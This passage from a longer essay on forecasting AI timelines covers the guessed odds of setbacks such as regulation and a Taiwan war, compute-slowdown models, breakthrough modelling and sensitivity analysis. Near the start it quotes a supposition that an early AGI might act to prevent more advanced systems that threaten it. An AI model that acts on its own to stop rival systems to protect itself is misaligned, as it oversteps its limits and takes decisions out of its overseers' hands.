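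They call their 70% for regulation a guess. It isn't based on any frequency, and they made it three years before the training pauses of 2026. They list technologies that people invented and then restricted or neglected, including biological weapons, human cloning and, in the United States from 2013 to 2017, genetic tests sold directly to consumers. They didn't calculate a rate from the list, which leaves out the technologies that governments allowed. Their 90% for AI-caused delay is also a guess. It covers the possibility that an early AGI warns people to slow down, or acts to prevent more advanced systems that might threaten it.

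The forecast depends far more on the probabilities guessed for each setback than on the number of setbacks included. If the chance of avoiding a regulatory setback were 90% instead of 70%, the chance of avoiding all five setbacks would rise from 38% to 48%. Leaving out depressions would raise it only to 40%.

### Objections to the estimate

Online critics of the essay mostly objected to its multiplying ten probabilities together. The product of ten uncertain steps is almost always small, and it will be too small if success in one step makes success in the others more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an example of this mistake. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to survive the sixth.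 Critics thought the steps in the AI forecast were linked in a similar way, because better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computation and better robots could all be parts of one trend.

They reply that each probability already assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster in a world on track for AGI than they otherwise would. This answers the objection in principle, but they don't say what most of the probabilities would be without that assumption, so readers can't tell whether they adjusted enough.

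Correlation between the setbacks matters less. A war could also bring regulation and a depression. If the setbacks always came together, the chance of avoiding them all could be as high as 70%, but the overall estimate would still be only 0.7%.

A more damaging objection is that the list includes events that could set AI back but none that could speed it up. One critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in the field. If each had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI before the deadline, the chance that at least one did would be 14%. Nearly all of that would be added to the original estimate of 0.4%, because transformative AGI would otherwise arrive too late in 99% of futures, and the total would be more than 30 times the original.

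The critic acknowledged that delays and accelerations are not symmetrical. If AGI is on track for 2041, a three-year delay is enough to miss the deadline, but if it is on track for 2070, only an enormous acceleration would meet it. Even so, a 1% chance for each of the three events would raise the estimate to about 3%. The reply was that the essay had not explicitly given these events any probability, and that doing so was very reasonable. This concession weakens the headline figure more than any dispute about war or regulation does. A simulation that includes only harmful shocks will have the same bias.

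Other critics thought the war figure relied too heavily on TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. Samsung was perhaps one generation behind, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had recently used Samsung's factories. The reply was that AGI would still be possible without TSMC but would take a few years longer, because Nvidia would have to outbid Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs to a different manufacturing process, fix early production faults and wait for new factories.

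In the same reply, the estimated chance that this delay would push AGI past 2043 was about 50%, down from 75% in the essay. Using 50% would raise the chance of avoiding all the setbacks from 38% to 43%. Another concession was that the war figure might rely too much on where companies make chips today, because one of the technical steps already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, and many of the new factories could be outside Taiwan.

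### Forecasts of a Taiwan conflict since 2023

Forecasters give very different probabilities for a limited clash over Taiwan, a blockade and an invasion. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts from 2013 to 2023. A significant proportion of experts thought China was likely to use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily to invade. Forecasters nevertheless rated the overall risk of war as low.

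The longest series of forecasts is for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) has received forecasts from more than 800 Metaculus users, and *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023) from about 90.

| Event | Date of forecast | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
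| Invasion | May 2023 | – | 29% | 40% |
| Invasion | July 2025 | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| Invasion | October 2025 | 15% | – | – |
| Invasion | November 2025 | 10% | – | – |
| Blockade | May 2023 | – | 35% | 45% |
| Blockade | June 2025 | – | 40% | 70% |

In May 2023, Metaculus forecasts gave a limited conflict with at least 100 deaths a 23% chance by 2026 and a 68% chance by 2050. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports odds from the prediction market Manifold of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Its author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

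The July 2025 Metaculus forecasts of an invasion imply a hazard rate that falls over time, from about 9% a year until 2028 to 7% a year for the next two years and 3% a year after that. Extending the 20% chance before 2028 at a constant rate, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did with their 14%, would have given a 58% chance before 2035 instead of 41%.

The probability of an invasion before 2028 then fell quickly, to 15% on casens's question in October and 10% in November. The shorter time left would by itself have lowered it only to about 17% by November, so the forecasters had become less worried about the near term.

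Later assessments reached similar conclusions. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, judged in March 2026 that China's armed forces would not be ready to attack in the near term because they had not adopted the joint training that a blockade or an invasion requires. Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* (2026) describes a Reuters report from October in which four sources, including two serving American officials, said an invasion before 2028 was becoming less likely. Anti-corruption purges had left China's top military body with two functioning members out of seven. China's leaders were also waiting for Taiwan's 2028 presidential election, and a fourth consecutive win for the governing party could persuade them that elections will not produce a friendlier government.

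This may postpone the risk more than reduce it. In June 2026, the small group of 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* still put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 41% if China does not renounce force and 10% if it does.

A modeller who accepts these assessments should let the rate change over time. Suppose the rate is 1% a year until the end of 2027 and 4% a year afterwards. Counting from October 2026, an invasion has about a 1% chance of coming before a milestone due at the start of 2028, and a 25% chance before one due at the start of 2035. The war therefore hardly affects a short forecast, even if its probability over 15 years is high. For comparison, Laplace's rule gave 25% for the 15 years from 2023.

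The simulation needs to model a blockade of Taiwan separately from an invasion. A blockade is more likely in these forecasts, and chip factories would probably survive it, so the supply of chips could recover sooner. China might also blockade the island before invading, so the modeller can first simulate whether a blockade begins and then use a higher rate of invasion while it lasts.

The forum post argues that most AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan as a reaction to AI, if they consider one at all. China has wanted the island for much longer than anyone has worried about AGI, so a war could easily start for other reasons. This is a good reason to give the hazard rate a part that doesn't depend on AI progress and add any effect of AI to it. The post also recommends that forecasters say when they have left out such a war and estimate how likely it is.

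### From lost compute to lost time

The modeller still has to work out how long a conflict would delay AI, and estimates of the damage to chip supply vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report in which other manufacturers need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

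To turn a loss of compute into a delay, the modeller needs to know how AI progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule for this. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute, E, for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

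If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Suppose training and experiments both keep a fixed share of total compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, the modeller doesn't need to know γ, λ or β:

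future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

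The test covers only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The direct measurements for Llama were made less carefully than METR's usual ones. The line also bends slightly at the top, which suggests extra compute may help less as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would on the trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years late, but that delay grows to seven years if the bend in the line is real.

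The rule assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which automated researchers improve AI ever faster without needing more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing as they have at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation doesn't include millions of automated researchers. If they could make up for scarce compute, the rule would overstate the delay from a Taiwan war, especially in the fastest runs.

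### A worked example

Suppose a milestone requires the time horizon to grow from about five hours to a working month. That takes five doublings. At four months each, they take 20 months. The rule gives these arrival times for different shocks that start now:

| Growth of compute | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Normal | 20 months |
| Halved for 12 months | 26 months |
| Halved for 20 months | 30 months |
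| Halved permanently | 40 months |
| Stopped for 12 months | 32 months |

In the second row, the horizon doubles one and a half times during the 12 slow months. The remaining three and a half doublings take 14 months at the normal speed.

The last row is probably too pessimistic. The rule describes steady growth, and a sudden stop is not steady. Researchers whose compute has stopped growing can still run experiments on the chips they have, so the algorithms keep improving, only more slowly each month. The equation for A shows by how much. If the growth rate of the algorithms was g when compute stopped growing, then t years later it is:

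g/(1 + βgt)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If β is 1, for example, the algorithms still improve by a factor of 2.3 in the first year without any growth in compute. With γ at 0.45, that lengthens the time horizon by about 45%. Even at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, the horizon would normally more than triple in a year, so most but not all of the year's progress is lost. For a short, sharp shock, the simulation should therefore follow the original equations step by step instead of using the rule.

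### Takeoff with ten times less compute

Some shocks would take away compute that companies already have. A treaty might require them to switch off most of their chips, or an attack might destroy their data centres. Another analysis uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a tenfold cut would slow takeoff, the period in which AI advances from automating research to far exceeding human ability. It compares a company whose compute stays frozen at its current level with one whose compute falls to a tenth of that level and stays there. In the median case, takeoff takes about six times as long after the cut, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

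The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the AI models it has already trained. Just after the cut, it can add to their training at only a tenth of the previous speed, so progress does slow tenfold at first. Its software keeps improving, though, and makes each remaining chip more productive, so the pace partly recovers. With λ and β as defined above, the long-run slowdown for a tenfold cut is:

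10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

If improvements very quickly become harder to find (a large β), the slowdown approaches a factor of ten. If they barely become harder to find, the slowdown is about 10^λ, which reflects only the direct loss of research effort. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the slowdown is a factor of 5.6.

This analysis and the rule from Whitfill and colleagues differ mainly on how much research depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If β is 1 and research depends on compute alone, λ is 0.95 and a tenfold cut slows takeoff by a factor of 9.4. If compute accounts for a third of research effort and labour for the rest, as in their version with human researchers, λ falls to 0.31 and the factor to 4.5. The AI Futures Project's model takes its value from a poll of AI researchers, so this number is also expert judgement.

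The sixfold slowdown also assumes that compute never recovers. If compute fell to a tenth of its previous level and then resumed its normal growth, the rule from Whitfill and colleagues would give a delay equal to the time needed to grow tenfold. With compute tripling each year, that is about 25 months.

The slowdown also depends on the date of the cut. In the AI Futures Project's model, it is closer to five if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder. One person who used a similar method to study military strikes estimated that destroying 90% of the leading company's compute and attacking the chip supply chain would delay superintelligence by about seven and a half years. The estimated delay fell to six months if the strike came when the training of that superintelligence was nearly complete.

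## How are sudden breakthroughs modelled?

Critics of the 0.4% estimate objected that it included setbacks but nothing that could speed AI up. A simulation that includes only setbacks is biased towards later dates, because each one can only delay the milestone.

Leaving out breakthroughs can bias a forecast substantially. In the earlier example with equal odds of arrival after 1, 3, 6 or 13 years, a setback with a 4% chance each year and a five-year delay lowered the chance of arrival within ten years from 75% to 69.6%. Suppose the model also includes a breakthrough that has a 4% chance each year, happens at most once and brings the milestone forward by up to five years. The chance of arrival within ten years then rises to 77.4%, because the breakthrough moves some of the delayed six-year runs and about a quarter of the thirteen-year runs inside the ten-year limit. Although the two shocks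 are equally likely and equally large, leaving out the breakthrough lowers the forecast by nearly eight percentage points.

A modeller who thinks breakthroughs are rarer than setbacks should give them a low probability instead of leaving them out.

### What counts as a breakthrough

Breakthroughs are usually harder to date than wars, because people tend to identify them months or years later, once they have seen what came of them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone counting breakthroughs that week could have reported 722, 719 or 372, and might have reported far fewer after waiting for mathematicians to decide which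 results mattered.

A list of famous breakthroughs has the same selection problem as a list of successful treaties, because it leaves out the failed ideas that looked just as promising at the time.

### Counting the same progress twice

Past breakthroughs helped to produce the trend that most AI models extend. If gradual growth is s, breakthroughs arrive at a rate λ and each adds J on average, then a line fitted to the record has this slope:

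fitted growth = s + λJ

A modeller who extends that line and then adds breakthroughs at the historical rate gets s + 2λJ.

For example, suppose an AI capability doubled twelve times in six years, with nine doublings coming gradually and three from breakthroughs worth one doubling each. A line fitted to all twelve rises by two doublings a year. If the simulation adds a further breakthrough every two years on average, the simulated capability grows by an average of 2.5 doublings a year, and a milestone ten doublings away arrives after about four years instead of five.

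The remedy is to subtract the breakthroughs from the trend before adding them as random events. Gradual growth is then 1.5 doublings a year, and breakthroughs add another 0.5 on average. The average pace matches the record, but the date of the milestone now varies from run to run. It has a 14% chance of arriving within four years and a 5% chance of taking more than six.

If the record contains no breakthrough of the kind being modelled, the modeller has nothing to subtract and can add the full hazard rate to the trend. This applies to breakthroughs larger than any in the record, whose rate is the hardest to estimate.

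### An unknown number of breakthroughs

A model made up entirely of breakthroughs has no fitted trend, so it can't count progress twice in this way. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses such a model to study how people save when they expect AI to replace human labour at an unknown date. The AI arrives after n technical breakthroughs, and each month is a trial that may produce one. Both n and the monthly chance of success are uncertain, so the model draws n from a range of whole numbers and the chance from a beta distribution.

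A beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b, which act like imaginary past successes and failures. Its mean is a/(a + b). If the monthly chance were known to be p, the nth breakthrough would come in month t with this probability:

C(t − 1, n − 1) pⁿ (1 − p)^(t − n)

Month t has to be a success, and C(t − 1, n − 1) is the number of ways to place the other n − 1 successes in the earlier months. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the negative beta binomial distribution, where T is the month of arrival and B is the beta function:

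P(T = t) = C(t − 1, n − 1) × B(a + n, b + t − n)/B(a, b)

In words, this is the distribution of the waiting time for n successes when nobody knows the chance of success.

For a small case, let a be 1 and b be 19, so that the average monthly chance is 5%. When a is 1, the probabilities for all months up to t add up to a product of n fractions:

P(T ≤ t) = t/(b + t) × (t − 1)/(b + t − 1) × …

The chance of two breakthroughs within a year is 12/31 × 11/30, or 14.2%. With b = 1 and one breakthrough, the formula is Laplace's rule. The table compares an uncertain monthly chance with one fixed at 5%.

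| Breakthroughs needed | Within 1 year, uncertain chance | Within 1 year, fixed chance | Within 5 years, uncertain chance | Within 5 years, fixed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 46.0% | 75.9% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 11.8% | 57.4% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| 1, 2 or 3, equally likely | 19.3% | 19.9% | 58.9% | 78.2% |

When a milestone needs only one breakthrough, uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance that it arrives within either period, as it did for a single shock. When a milestone needs several, uncertainty can also make a very early date more likely, because the breakthroughs all happen quickly in runs where the sampled monthly chance is high.

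In the standard form of this distribution, one value of p applies to every breakthrough in a run. Maresca describes breakthroughs of differing difficulty, which would mean drawing a new p for each. In the small case, drawing separately would lower the chance of completing two or three breakthroughs within one or five years, because a single hard breakthrough can delay the milestone.

Maresca chose the parameters to match two existing sets of forecasts, Cotra's and those on Metaculus, not from a count of breakthroughs. He then cut the distribution off at 60 years and assigned the remaining probability to the AI never arriving. The model therefore reproduces those forecasts in a smoother form and adds no evidence about when the AI will arrive. Its advantage is that readers can put in their own beliefs about how many breakthroughs remain and how hard they are.

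The people in Maresca's model learn only from the fact that the AI has not yet arrived. If the milestone in the small case needs three breakthroughs and the first year passes without it, they would give it a 12% chance of arriving in the second year. Someone who had seen no breakthroughs in the first year should give it 1.8%, and someone who had seen two should give it 64%. Maresca suggests that future work add learning from observed breakthroughs, which would make the forecast much more informative, but only for people who can recognise a breakthrough when it happens.

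### Progress as a series of random ideas

Li and colleagues also build all progress out of discrete steps, but their steps speed one another up. They start from a smooth equation in a 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, for a world in which AI does all the work of AI research:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. As in the model from Whitfill and colleagues, β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, but λ now sets how much extra research labour helps. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so ε is 0.39. Because ε is positive, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite on a finite date. Chan and colleagues assume the equation stops applying at that point.

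If software quality initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the growth rate g is ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month. The date is then:

1/(εg) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.65 months

In Li and colleagues' version, A stays constant until a new idea arrives, then jumps by a fixed percentage. The waiting time for each idea is random, with a hazard rate proportional to A^ε, so each idea makes the next one likely to come sooner. If each idea doubles A, the first takes 4.5 months on average and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The waits add up to 19.0 months on average, and the number of ideas then becomes infinite. Li and colleagues call this point the explosion time.

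| Gain from each idea | Average explosion time | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | about 1 in 9 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14.0% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 19.6% |

When ideas are small and numerous, the luck averages out and the date is close to 16.65 months. With fewer, larger ideas, the date depends mostly on the first few waits, and both very early and very late dates are more likely. Every row has the same initial growth in doublings per month, so there is no double counting.

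The 14–20% chance of an explosion within a year depends heavily on that way of holding the trend constant. A tenfold idea counts as 3.3 doublings, and the first one takes 15 months on average. The modeller could instead match average growth in A itself. A tenfold idea would then count as adding nine times the current level, and the first would take 58 months on average. Using that rate in Li and colleagues' formula lowers the chance of an explosion within a year from 19.6% to about 0.3%. For ideas that double A, the chance falls from 14.0% to less than 5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the early-arrival figures depend on this choice.

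They also warn that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. Nobody has measured the size of an idea in their sense, and the modelled period begins only once AI does all the research, so the 14–20% doesn't apply to the next calendar year. Their model is biased towards fast progress, unlike a list of setbacks, because every idea is an improvement and neither compute nor data can run short. In a separate smooth model, they show that any fixed delay between finding an idea and using it keeps A finite, although growth remains extremely fast.

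The strength of the feedback matters at least as much as luck. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of λ/β with a 90% range from 0.727 to 2.094, and an explosion requires a value above 1. Li and colleagues use a distribution that matches this range and get a 74% chance that the feedback is strong enough. If it is, the smooth equation gives a median of 17.3 months, but a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

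Watching progress would give little warning if ideas were large. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea, knows the starting rate and has to tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error. If each idea doubles A, she needs to see nine ideas, which takes 17 months on average and leaves less than two months before the explosion. If each idea raises A by 1%, she needs to see 130, but this takes under seven months and leaves about ten months. A real observer would do worse, because she would see papers and product releases instead of ideas.

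### How often other technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies is a possible reference class for breakthroughs in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

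The group looked for cases likely to contain jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions, many from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). It then examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which exceeded a hundred. Only 14 of those 39 clearly departed from a well-established trend, and they came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, transatlantic telegraph and intercontinental missile.

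AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 of these large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. It also reports that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If four record-setting AI systems appear each year, that implies a 5.5% chance of a jump each year, about 55 times the chance implied by the yearly rate. Some of the trends cover thousands of years with few measurements, which makes the yearly rate particularly unreliable. Because the group chose trends that were likely to jump, it describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends.

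The curve chosen for the trend also affects the count. AI Impacts found a total of 17 jumps of more than ten years' progress in two measures of British warship size when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Similarly, a forecasting model that assumes faster-than-exponential growth in AI may already include progress that another modeller would call a breakthrough.

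Some jumps came from steady progress crossing a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When they managed it in 1919, the record roughly quadrupled. AI systems could likewise improve steadily but become useful for a job suddenly, once they make few enough mistakes. A modeller can represent this with a threshold in the simulation instead of a random shock.

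Other jumps began a period of faster growth. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A simulation that added only the initial jump would miss most of the effect.

On average, large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in each trend. A line fitted through such a trend already includes the jumps, so a modeller who then added them separately would overstate growth by about 14%.

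AI hardly appears in the count. Neither AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced a jump of more than ten years. This is weak evidence that AI progress comes from many small innovations, because ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. If time horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump would multiply them by about a billion. A one-year jump would multiply them by only eight but could still move a milestone by a year, and AI Impacts did not count jumps that small. Its figures can therefore give a rough upper limit on the rate of enormous breakthroughs, but they don't provide a rate for the smaller ones that matter to most AI forecasts.

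### The change of pace in 2024

A single innovation seems to have sped up AI progress recently. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, became widespread after OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tested whether progress sped up at about that time on four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index (which combines many benchmarks), METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

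Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks, had not sped up, perhaps because each model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there was only about a year of earlier data. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have changed as much.

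In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, but starting in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out five months after the April date, so they can't fully explain the faster growth in the index. Companies were also changing how they trained their models and letting them use more computing power to answer each question. As with the warships, several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as a sudden break.

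The initial jump was small by historical standards. In Epoch AI's scores, the best model rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in December, which would have taken about 15 months at the old pace of 8 points a year. By AI Impacts' measure, that put it about eight months ahead of the old trend, although the May score has an uncertainty range of 125 to 134. The faster growth matters more, because at 15 points a year, a milestone 30 points away arrives after two years instead of nearly four.

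This evidence is more useful for estimating the size of a breakthrough than its frequency. The capabilities index covers about four years up to the end of 2025 and contains one clear change of pace. Even if that change was a random event, a standard 95% interval for the rate of such events runs from about 0.006 a year, or one in 160 years, to 1.4 a year. Epoch AI also looked for a break after people had already noticed faster progress, so one event in four years is a biased sample.

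The start date of the data also matters. A trend line from late 2021 to the end of 2025 rises about 11 points a year, which mixes the two periods. A modeller who uses that line and adds a chance of another reasoning-sized breakthrough counts part of the first one twice. It would be more consistent to start from the recent pace, which Epoch AI puts at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, and add only further changes in pace.

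METR's recent estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic may point to another change. Globaia summarises the estimate as progress having about doubled, though METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the increase came from AI systems doing more of the research, it was not the kind of breakthrough that a hazard rate describes. Models such as Kwa's already calculate how automated research speeds up progress, so a separate shock would count the same acceleration twice.

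## How can the chosen numbers be tested and revised?

A modeller can at least use sensitivity analysis to find out how much the results depend on the chosen hazard rate. She changes one input, keeps the others fixed and runs the simulation again. In the earlier example with equal odds of arrival after 1, 3, 6 or 13 years, the shock had a 4% chance each year and caused a five-year delay. The table shows how the chance of arrival within ten years changes with other values.

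| Yearly chance of the shock | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| 4% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 54.0% |

With a five-year delay, raising the yearly chance of a shock from 1% to 10% lowers the forecast by about ten percentage points. At a 4% chance, doubling the delay to ten years lowers it by about four. Changing one input at a time can miss how they combine, though. Starting from a forecast of 69.6%, the 10% chance alone lowers it by 6.3 points and the ten-year delay alone by 3.9, but together they lower it by 15.6. The longer delay makes the one-year and three-year runs miss the deadline too, so a more frequent shock lowers the forecast more.

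The forecast changes only at certain delay lengths. Any delay of up to four years leaves it at 75%, because the six-year runs still arrive in time, and any delay of more than nine years has the same effect as ten. The forecast would change more smoothly in a model with thousands of different dates.

The modeller should also test the inputs unrelated to the shock. Suppose she would accept any weight from 10% to 40% for the 13-year date, with the other three dates sharing the rest equally. At a 4% hazard and a five-year delay, the forecast falls from 83.5% to 55.7% as that weight increases. This spread is wider than any in the table, so she should probably spend her next month studying the trend instead of the shock, if a month's work could narrow the range.

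### When would a decision change?

An influential input isn't worth researching if no plausible value of it would change what anyone does. Suppose a university can spend £2 million on a programme that will save it £3 million if the milestone arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above two-thirds. With a five-year delay, the forecast reaches that threshold when:

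0.5 + 0.25(1 − p)⁶ = 2/3

The solution is a yearly chance, p, of about 6.5%. If the experts' estimates run from 1% to 5%, the university can buy the programme without agreeing on an exact hazard rate. If the university needed only a 50% chance of arrival, no hazard rate would change the decision, because the one-year and three-year runs always arrive in time.

When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the modeller can calculate how much it is worth to learn the true rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, buying the programme now has an expected gain of about £52,000. If the university could learn the true rate first, it would buy only at 1%, and its expected gain would be £103,000. Learning the true rate is therefore worth about £51,000, and a study that costs more than that isn't worth commissioning.

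### Ranges instead of single numbers

A modeller who feels unable to say which values between 1% and 10% are likelier can use an imprecise probability, a range with no distribution inside it. The climate scientists did this when they gave lower and upper probabilities for tipping points. The modeller runs the model at both ends of the range and reports an interval. If the delay could be anything from five to ten years, the interval for arrival within ten years is 54% to 74%.

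The lowest and highest values of an input don't always produce the lowest and highest outputs, so the modeller also has to check values in between. For example, the chance that a shock first strikes in years four to six is 3% if its yearly chance is 1%, 25% if its yearly chance is 20%, and 11% if its yearly chance is 50%. The last figure is lower than the second because a shock that frequent has usually struck before year four.

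One reason to use a single number is that decisions require one. An interval that includes values on both sides of two-thirds doesn't settle whether the university should buy the programme. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that ranges can also lead people to refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone puts the chance of a war between 10% and 80%. One bet loses her £10 if the war happens and wins her £15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins her £15 if the war happens and loses her £10 if it doesn't. Each bet has an expected loss at one end of her range, so she may refuse both, although taking both would earn her £5 whatever happens. She can avoid this by considering the bets together, but only if she knows that she will be offered both.

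A forecast given as a single number, such as 70%, can also be scored with the Brier score. There is no agreed way to score a range such as "54% to 74%", and a forecaster who makes her ranges wide enough will never look wrong.

The argument against this approach is that it gives false precision. A figure of 69.6% looks like a measurement, but here it depends on a guess of 4%. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND argued in 2003 that planners often face deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. They recommended running a model under many combinations of assumptions and looking for plans that do reasonably well in most of them. In the table above, the university's programme pays for itself in three of the six combinations and loses money in the other three. The university can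 see this without assigning probabilities to the combinations, and it might respond by looking for a cheaper programme that it could expand later.

This is a good way to improve a plan, but choosing between a cheap plan and an expensive one still requires judging how likely the bad combinations are. A published forecast should therefore include a central figure that others can score, an interval, and the inputs that produce each end of the interval.

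Two modellers who start with the same central estimate may also revise it very differently after new evidence. Suppose both put a shock's rate at 1% a year, but one uses a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 50 and the other uses one with a = 5 and b = 500. If one shock occurs in the next four years, the first modeller's estimate rises to 2.8% a year and the second's only to 1.2%.

### Updating after a first event

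Those estimates come from the gamma-Poisson model described earlier, which handles events as easily as quiet years. After k events in T years, the modeller adds k to a and T to b:

average rate = (a + k)/(b + T)

The chance of at least one event in the next t years is then:

1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))ᵃ⁺ᵏ

This example uses a = 0.5 and b = 0, which is close to Jeffreys's prior, and a four-year record. With no events, the average rate is 0.5/4, or 0.125 a year, and the chance of an event in the next year is 10.6%. One event in the record raises the rate to 1.5/4, or 0.375 a year, and the chance to 28.4%.

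The first event multiplies the estimated rate by (a + 1)/a compared with a record of the same length with no events, where a is the number of imaginary events in the prior. This factor doesn't depend on how many years have passed. The rate triples if a is 0.5, doubles if a is 1, and rises by a fifth if a is 5. A modeller should choose a before the event happens, because afterwards she can choose it to get almost any revision she likes.

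### The AI training pauses of 2026

The model requires a count of events, but events can be hard to count, as they were in 2026. AI companies had delayed products for safety reasons before 2026. The newsletter MTS Live reports that OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 by seven months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had delayed the first version of its model Claude by roughly six months. These delays affected releases, though, and the companies could continue training.

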